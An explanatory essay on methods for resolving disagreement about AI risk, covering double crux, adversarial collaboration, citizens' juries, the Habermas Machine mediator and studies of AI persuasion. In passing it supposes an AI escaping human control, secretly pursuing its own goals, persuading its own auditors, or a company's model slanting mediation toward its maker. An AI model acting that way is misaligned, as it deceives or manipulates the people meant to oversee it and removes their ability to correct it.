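Lastly, they disagree about conduct, and largely talk past each other. Alexander accused Pinker of making or helping to spread claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker answered that he had never criticised Alexander or called him names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stands by his view that most of the scenarios are "preposterous". But Alexander was objecting to how a group was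 treated ("calling us paranoid"), and Pinker doesn't answer that by saying he was civil to Alexander himself.

In his 2023 remark, Pinker mostly criticises a way of reasoning, which is fair. But he also says that the people who worry about AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. The words in brackets are about who these people are and add nothing to the argument. Singal, who donates to effective altruist causes, concedes that many people in AI safety are a bit odd but thinks this has no bearing on whether they are right.

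### What they agree on

Robbins thinks the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are quarrelling about. The two have a good deal in common:

- Both think a live debate is a poor way to find the truth.
- Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it.
- Neither wants to ban AI now. Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research doesn't succeed.

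Both have also made concessions. Pinker admitted in September that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, and that he hadn't expected AI companies to release them so recklessly. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and he wants to address them through careful engineering with independent oversight and legal accountability. Alexander accepts that AI is still worse than people at some things and that its progress will eventually level off, but he sees no reason to think it will do so just short of human ability. He wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow down.

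Pinker would have found it harder to make his concessions on a stage, where Alexander could have seized on them immediately. The letters also gave Alexander most of what he had wanted from a debate, because he could compare Pinker's old predictions with what later models had done. But the slow format let the argument spread to other topics, and by November they were arguing about whether AI can suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker called concern about AI suffering "depraved", while Alexander compared those who dismiss it to surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. A moderator might have kept them to what they expect AI to do.

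Pinker suggested that people who like betting should bet on predictions they can check, not on how an audience will vote. This is sensible but hard to do. Alexander had forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, which he defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a bet at 3 to 1, the odds that match 25%, on whether employment in such jobs would start to collapse. But AI could be able to do a job years before any employer used it. According to the commenter, Alexander gave only a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. His two forecasts put the chance of both events at about 12.5%, or odds of 7 to 1, and the second might not happen until 2037. The commenter thought a bet that far ahead would be impractical. Alexander and Pinker would have the same trouble finding an event that they disagree about and that is near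 enough to bet on.

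## Methods for opponents to examine their disagreement together

Pinker and Alexander exchanged letters for two months without a moderator to tell them when they had stopped discussing the same thing. Other methods give opponents a joint task, which can be as small as agreeing on a summary or as large as running an experiment.

### Restating the other side's view

Maureen explains her view, and Pavel has to put it into his own words before he may answer it. If she says he got it wrong, she corrects him and he tries again until she accepts his version. Then they swap roles. The psychologist Carl Rogers proposed this rule in 1951. Because Maureen decides whether the summary is right, Pavel can't refute an easier argument that she never made.

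Alexander could have used the rule in 2025. That April, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". He argued that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think human brains are near the limit of forecasting ability.

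But Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so their prediction wasn't about brains. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can already get almost everything out of the available data. They had read Alexander's reply several times and still couldn't work out where they disagreed with him. If he had first had to summarise their prediction to their satisfaction, they could have quickly corrected him, and he could then have argued against their actual claim, that a cleverer forecaster would find little more in the same data.

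Narayanan and Kapoor decided against answering an opponent point by point because they expected to misread him, as he had misread them. They prefer moderated conversations and had held eight to ten in the previous year. People can clear up misunderstandings immediately in conversation, and they find it easier to ask stupid questions because they edit the recording before publishing it.

Restating an opposing view accurately helps people find out what they disagree about, which they need to know before trying anything more ambitious. It doesn't necessarily move them towards that view. Participants in the eight-week project on AI risk learned each other's main arguments but barely changed their forecasts.

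### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. The person who accepts A would give it up if B were false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B were true.

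Suppose Maureen and Pavel's committee is considering a clause that would let the government stop a company from training an AI model. Maureen says that without it, AI could escape human control before anyone had time to pass a law. Pavel says there will be plenty of time. They might proceed like this:

1. They agree to discuss whether to vote for the clause, not whether AI is dangerous. CFAR recommends arguing about actions where possible, because they are easier to evaluate than general beliefs.
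2. Each writes down, alone, what would change their vote. Maureen would drop the clause if AI research were going to keep depending on people, since progress would then be slow enough for legislators to respond. Pavel would support it if AI could do the research by itself, since progress might then be too fast for them.
3. They compare notes and find the same question: will AI soon be able to do AI research without people?
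4. They make the question checkable. "Soon" becomes "by the end of 2028". For "do AI research", they decide to give AI agents the main questions of ten finished but unpublished papers, with a week and a budget for each. The papers' authors will grade the results, and the agents pass if at least five are good enough for a leading conference.
5. Each imagines both results and asks whether their vote would really change. If Pavel pictures the agents passing and finds that he would still vote no, they haven't found his crux and have to go back to the second step.

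The opponents still don't know whether AI can do the research, but they now agree on what follows if it can, which CFAR counts as progress in itself.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this test. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of credit for running AI models on each. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The people who wrote the papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half their credit, and mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. A different model failed in much the same ways when the researchers repeated one of the tests.

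Under their agreement, this result should make Maureen less keen on the clause. She needn't drop it yet, because the deadline is 2028 and companies have already released newer models. Two papers is also a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach.

True cruxes are rarer than they sound. If Maureen would drop the clause whenever AI can't do research alone, then to be consistent she must be at least as sure that AI will manage the research as she is that the clause is needed. If she is 80% sure the clause is needed but only 50% sure AI will manage the research, she must have other reasons for wanting the clause, such as the danger of terrorists misusing a model. A failed test might then lower her confidence without changing her vote. Many people's opinions about AI probably rest on several reasons like this. CFAR advises someone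 with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, to say so and carry on. The two people can then rank their reasons by how much each one matters to them and start with the most important.

### When the two people's cruxes differ

The procedure can also fail when each person has a valid crux that the other doesn't share. Suppose Pavel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. They don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software, and a better design won't remove them. Pavel would then care little whether the research agents passed. He would rather know how quickly hospitals and banks are handing decisions over to AI. Maureen might find that irrelevant, since an AI could do a great deal of damage before any hospital used it.

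Alexander and the two Princeton researchers had this problem. Self-improvement was a crux for Alexander, and he was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They replied that their cruxes were quite different from his, though they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still called their framework correct "unless and until" there is some such break with the past. So the same test result could change Alexander's mind but make Narayanan only a little less confident.

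The two sides may have a better double crux in whether people can control an AI that doesn't share their goals. Alexander's reply disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor call this their main argument about safety and say that such control doesn't seem particularly hard to achieve. Both sides therefore think a lot depends on it. But this question is much harder to test than the one about research, because they disagree mainly about AI more capable than the people controlling it.

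The evidence that double crux works comes mostly from the experience of people who teach it. CFAR describes its instructions as closer to a "folk recipe" than a finished product and asks readers to send in anecdotes. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, labels the material "preliminary/tentative". *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, a sympathetic essay, says the technique hadn't spread beyond circles close to CFAR. The instructions also require both people to be humble, curious and willing to assume good faith, and two such people might have a productive conversation without any technique.

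### Opponents who run the experiment together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents choose the question and also carry out the test. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists from three camps. One camp thinks conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals do, another thinks the two are about equally rigid, and the third thinks extremists on both sides are the most rigid.

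They started by listing 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used. They each rated every measure separately, and then the group dropped any that a member considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people move their beliefs towards new evidence. They tested political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that were fair to both parties. In one pair, the first statement was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. They left the data analysis to a colleague who had no part in the design and hadn't led any published work supporting either camp.

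In two studies with 6,181 participants, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. This means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. Extremism also had very small effects. The three camps therefore had very little to disagree about on the only measure they all trusted. But they had deliberately not fixed in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, so each camp could still make some case that it had been right.

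*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the experiences of 29 scholars who worked on 13 adversarial collaborations. Asked whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, ten described a change, seven described none, and twelve gave a complicated answer. One of those twelve said the studies had shown when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. Nobody said that the results fitted their opponent's theory better than their own, and five complained that their adversary hadn't changed their views enough.

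Most of the 29 thought the joint work was better than their other research, and 27 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. These opinions are probably too favourable, because the researchers contacted 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, two of the three researchers who wrote the survey, also took part in the study of political rigidity, so they aren't neutral about the method.

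AI can do some of the preparation. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two camps over how people judge the make-up of a crowd. People who look at a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to a minority. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when that group is also a minority where they live. For example, someone from a town with few Asian residents might overestimate the number of Asian faces more than someone from a mostly Asian town would.

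Language models sorted the two camps' claims, picked out the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The scientists refined the drafts into two preregistered studies, which found that people did overestimate more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses. Mellers and colleagues point out that they didn't compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the models may have contributed little beyond convenience. The camps also had a question that an experiment could answer, which people who argue about extinction lack.

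### The joint essay on "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The best example from the AI debate is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in Asterisk. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027" with others, published it with Narayanan and Kapoor. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft, which they revised until it represented their views.

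In April that year, the two groups had predicted very different futures. In "AI 2027", AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates sharply, and superintelligence follows within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to bring gradual economic growth, much like electricity or the internet, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. But in July, Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

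The essay avoids a common confusion by defining "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. This definition let the two groups separate what they agree on from what they don't.

| Subject | What both groups say | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
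| Timing | Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Whether it will arrive within about ten years |
| Effects of strong AGI | If it arrived that soon, it would not be a normal technology | Whether building it requires slow feedback from the real world |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold a superhuman AI |
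| AI that does AI research | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether such research would cause an explosion of progress or hit bottlenecks |

They also agree on several policies. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they don't want current AI to have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They think the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good.

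Some of this agreement required little concession from either group. AI that matches the best humans at everything is hardly normal by any definition, and both groups say only that AI "could" beat the benchmarks by 2028, which they could say whatever they expected. The essay also doesn't show that anyone persuaded anyone else. The three "AI 2027" authors had moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2033 and 2035, but they attribute this to events and a better forecasting model. The agreement on policies is more valuable, because a legislator could act on it without knowing which group is right.

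### What has happened since

The forecast about benchmarks has held up well. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* reports that models had started to reach the top of most major benchmarks by April 2026.

The two groups' agreement about timing didn't last. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had only barely accepted "probably not before 2029". At first, events seemed to favour caution. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. But in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project shortened its forecasts slightly again. By late November, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we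 should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

Both groups made another forecast that looks wrong. They expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But thezvi's *AI #189* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of three hours of computing each. Narayanan or Kokotajlo could reply that mathematics isn't an experimental science, or that people chose the problems, but those would be generous readings of the forecast. Agreement between opponents probably made the forecast look safer than it was.

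The authors had also promised to keep working together on measurements that would show which future was coming. Kapoor and Narayanan's study of research agents is one such measurement, but none of the "AI 2027" authors helped to write it. If Kokotajlo had helped to design the test and said beforehand what a failure would mean, his side would find the result harder to dismiss. In a comment under the essay, a reader had asked whether progress would take off if AI did 60 to 70% of the work of AI research but people still had to supply the creative ideas. That is a practical question because the agents in the study succeeded at engineering but failed at research.

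### Which conditions help

People who have tried these methods recommend similar conditions, but they have measured very little. Scholars in the survey advised others to work on a well-defined disagreement, agree on the methods in writing before collecting data, and find a referee both sides trust. The three referees who took part described pausing heated meetings and moving the two sides into separate email threads. One avoided learning which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

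A narrow question and agreed measures have the strongest support, because the researchers who studied faces in a crowd had both and converged. Privacy has less support. Narayanan and Kapoor found it useful, but the survey didn't cover it. Most of the scholars said that adversarial collaborations took more time than ordinary projects, but the eight-week project on AI risk showed that time alone isn't enough to produce agreement.

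None of these studies varied one condition while keeping the others the same. A researcher could do that by recruiting 100 pairs of people who disagree about AI, giving a randomly chosen half of the pairs a referee, and asking everyone before and after their discussion what they believe and what would change their minds.

Even then, the results would apply only to people willing to take part. The survey's most common advice was to choose a respectful and curious adversary, which probably improves a collaboration but leaves out the people who most need one. The joint essay followed months of cordial debate between its co-authors. In November 2026, Patel expected a debate between Kokotajlo and another AI researcher, Ege Erdil, but was surprised by how much they agreed. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%, and neither thought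 the gap was huge. Maureen and Pavel, who differ by a factor of a hundred, would have a much harder time.

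## Citizens' deliberation and AI as a mediator

Maureen and Pavel had made up their minds about AI long before they met. Their committee could put the licensing bill to people who have never argued about AI, give them evidence and time, and see what they conclude. Governments and researchers have tried this with other disputed technologies, and since 2023 with AI. Some researchers have also used AI as the mediator.

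### How a citizens' jury or deliberative poll works

A citizens' jury is a small group, often 12 to 25 people, who question witnesses over several days and write recommendations. A citizens' assembly does the same with more people. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, participants finish by answering a survey, so they don't have to agree on a text. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar events worldwide.

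For a deliberative poll on the licensing bill, the organisers would:

1. Invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the country in age, sex, region and education.
2. Survey them, along with a control group who won't deliberate.
3. Send the participants a briefing that both a concerned and a sceptical researcher have checked for balance.
4. Put them in small groups with a moderator who stops anyone from dominating. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other.
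5. Survey the participants and the control group again.

Suppose support for licences rises from 40% to 55% among the participants. Over the same weeks, after news of another hack, support in the control group rises from 40% to 44%. The estimated effect of deliberating is then 11 points, provided the two groups were alike at the start. The design can't show whether the briefing, the experts or the other participants changed people's minds.

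Random invitations reduce the self-selection that was the worst problem of the Harvard event, where the audience had chosen to hear about extinction. Some self-selection remains, because people who give up a weekend to discuss AI policy are probably more interested in politics than people who decline.

### GM crops and nanotechnology in Britain

In 2003 the British government paid for a public debate, called GM Nation?, on whether to grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people filled one in. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. Because these people had chosen to take part, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public to meet twice, two weeks apart, and read about the subject in between. They started out less hostile, but most of their doubts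 grew as they learned more, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. Independent evaluators led by Tom Horlick-Jones found that the wider public was also uneasy, but much less firmly opposed than the questionnaires suggested.

In March 2004, ministers announced that they approved one GM maize in principle and opposed two other crops. They based this mainly on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife, and rejected the complete ban that many participants had wanted. The maize's manufacturer abandoned it within weeks because of the conditions attached, so farmers didn't grow it.

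NanoJury UK, a 2005 citizens' jury on nanotechnology, had less official standing. Cambridge and Newcastle universities, Greenpeace and the Guardian organised it, with about 20 randomly chosen people in Halifax, Yorkshire. The jurors wanted public money to go to nanotechnology that would create jobs or improve health, and they wanted manufacturers to test and label new nanoparticles. They produced a shared list of recommendations, whereas Kahan's American volunteers had divided along cultural lines after reading two paragraphs on the same subject. That is encouraging, although a jury required to make recommendations will nearly always agree on some. No minister had promised to follow them, and it is hard to find a law or a budget that changed because of them.

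### Deliberations on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to ask the public about AI. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans voted on pairs of statements about making AI safe, and could add their own. The winning statement, written by a participant, was that people should fully understand AI and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. The least popular was that we should scrap regulation and let AI "run wild". OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. But people voted alone, only six joined a later discussion with the company, and nobody measured whether views changed, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to a jury.

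The organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. This made sense because they wanted ideas for testing language models, but it meant the vote couldn't show how many people wanted AI development to stop.

Later exercises came closer to the full method:

- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67.
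- In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as an agent having to ask before it completes an action.
- In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected residents wrote 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. They thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.
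- In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected Europeans finished a three-month panel on democracy, with AI among its topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they made 23 recommendations, which the European Commission says will inform its work. That commits the Commission to very little.

Where organisers have reported changes of view, people usually became more comfortable with AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a list of research from the centre that houses Fishkin's lab, includes a poll with a control group in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in public decisions became more supportive of them. After another forum, held in several countries, the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of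 Generative AI*. The GM groups moved the other way, so learning about a technology doesn't reliably make people like it or fear it. The choice of examples may matter a good deal, because a briefing about faster medical diagnosis and one about the Hugging Face hack could both be accurate and still move people in different directions.

Catastrophic risk was not the main subject of any of these exercises, and some organisers avoided it on purpose. The AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, hosted a People's Panel on AI. Connected by Data (2024) reports that the Fringe began as an attempt to discuss AI's current effects on society "rather than purely existential harms".

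One small inquiry did discuss superintelligence. Its members met for five weeks from October 2025. In a transcript, Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one member called for preventive measures before such a system exists. Another complained that even the most knowledgeable people who want to stop AI can't suggest a feasible way to do it. The members were volunteers, so their conclusions are weak evidence of what the public would decide. The first recommendation in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) is about the water and energy that data centres use.

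A citizens' jury may not be the right body to estimate the chance of extinction. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but bad at diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and expertise. An assembly could also set limits on emergency powers in advance and later judge whether officials had respected them. On this view, a jury could tell Maureen and Pavel whether the public would accept a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in return for better medicine, and when a government may order a company to switch a model off, but it couldn't tell them whether 20% or 0.2% is closer to the truth.

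But the jurors would need some idea of how large the risk is before they could say whether it is acceptable. The two sides would probably argue over what to include in that part of the briefing and how to word it. Giving LeCun and Yampolskiy equal space would look fair to many people, but others would say it exaggerated the support for one of them.

### The Habermas Machine

Deliberation is also slow and expensive, and a moderator can only manage a small group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could take over part of the work. Their system is called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like this:

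1. About five people each write a short opinion, in private, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system treats the predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election. It counts them in a way that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
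5. The people see the leading drafts and rank them for real.
6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system drafts new versions that take account of the criticisms, and the group votes again.

The participants never talk to each other. The process is much like a human mediator meeting each side separately before proposing a deal.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the group's favourite statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, and people tend to like longer statements, but participants still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. This is a fair test against ordinary people who are trying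 hard, but it doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator. The comparison also left out the round of criticism for both the AI and the human mediators.

The criticism seems to have helped. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They also rated revisions that used their criticisms above statements drafted without those criticisms, so the order of the statements doesn't fully explain the preference. The first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, at 29% on average, and the revised statements weighted them at 36%.

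People's own positions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups that preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's converged about as much as those that preferred the AI's. The procedure may therefore matter more than whether a human or an AI writes the draft.

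The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the British population to discuss nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Experts who have argued about AI for years are probably as unlikely to change their minds as people arguing about Brexit, but much of the public may still be as open to changing their minds about AI as these participants were about prisons.

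The system doesn't check facts, so five misinformed people may get a well-written statement of their shared mistake. The participants also heard no expert witnesses. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't want discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and his colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. Such a statement would be useful to Maureen and Pavel. One so vague that both could sign it would be worse, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that larger groups may well get short, bland statements.

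### AI that argues for a conclusion

A mediator looks for any wording that both sides accept, while a persuader tries to bring the listener to a conclusion already chosen. Language models can do either, but the evidence that they can persuade people is stronger than the evidence that they can mediate.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The model used facts to answer each person's own reasons for the belief. One possible explanation was that people trust a machine because it doesn't belong to a political side. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had 955 people talk to the same model, telling some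 that it was an AI and others that it was an expert.

Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12%, and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 6%. What people thought they were talking to made no detectable difference. Many of those told they were talking to an expert clearly believed it, since 45% wrote something that implied a human partner and only 21% suspected an AI. So the arguments themselves seem to have changed people's minds, and a human expert with the same facts ready might do equally well.

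Few people have them ready, though. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the model had a clear advantage over human opponents only when it knew things like the listener's age and politics. By June 2026, newer models no longer needed this information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of people in text conversations about ten British policy questions. The table shows how far each moved listeners' agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to an unrelated chat.

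| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were almost completely unable to tell which partners had made false claims. So a model that makes many half-true points might persuade about as well as an honest one.

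When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, about 21 pence of a £1 bonus compared with 7 pence, but the researchers found no lasting effect of either on a later donation.

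Conspiracy theories are an easy case in one respect, because the researchers knew which side was wrong. Before programming a model to correct mistaken beliefs about extinction, someone has to decide whether Maureen or Pavel is mistaken. The same model could argue either of them towards the other's view, depending on its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which language models talked people into conspiracy theories.

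A model can also change people's views without being told to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models or, as a control, chat about travel. They compared the results with earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. On average, the models tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the conversations with AI left it about the same. Talking to people from the other party may narrow that gap in a way that talking to a well-informed model doesn't.

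### When the mediator's maker has a stake

Suppose the committee asks an AI company's model to mediate between Maureen and Pavel on whether AI companies should need a licence. The company has an interest in the answer, and its model could serve that interest without lying, by describing voluntary safety promises as the common ground and licences as one side's demand. If licences would hurt the company's smaller rivals more than the company itself, the slant might favour licences instead.

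This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The median estimate of existential risk from AI across language models is 10%, fifty times Pavel's own estimate, so he could fairly object to using one as a mediator. If Maureen fears that AI systems may secretly pursue goals of their own, she won't want one to help decide how closely people should watch it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the same danger, that a misaligned system could use persuasion on its auditors.

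Most of the researchers who built and tested the Habermas Machine worked at Google DeepMind. They found no sign that groups shifted towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured. That is reassuring about prisons and the voting age, where Google has little at stake, but it doesn't show that a Google model would be neutral about regulating Google. One could test this by giving models from several companies the same set of opinions on the voting age, and another shared set on AI licences. If the models' statements differed much more on licences, the committee would have a reason to worry.

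The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants AI companies to host a public consultation on AI because nobody else can reach a billion people quickly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she accepts that if a single company's model produced the draft, there would be no independent record to check it against. She suggests having several models debate each other, which would at least leave a record, and then letting citizens' assemblies amend or replace the result. Tessler and his colleagues propose another check, in which participants see how the system predicted they would vote and can correct the prediction.

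The companies' record on consulting the public gives some reason for doubt. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and in some respects it was less biased than the standard version. But Landemore writes that in January 2026 a small team at the company wrote the new principles for its models, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of consulting the public, and Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never led to anything on the scale the company could afford. Public bodies may not be ready to take over. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

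None of these experiments reports a result on whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *DeliberationBench* comes closest, since 34 of its 65 proposals concerned AI chatbots, but these dealt with questions such as how human a chatbot should seem and which sources it should use. A system like the Habermas Machine could probably draft a statement on accident reporting that Maureen and Pavel would both sign, but they already agreed on that, and their estimates of the risk would still differ by a factor of a hundred.
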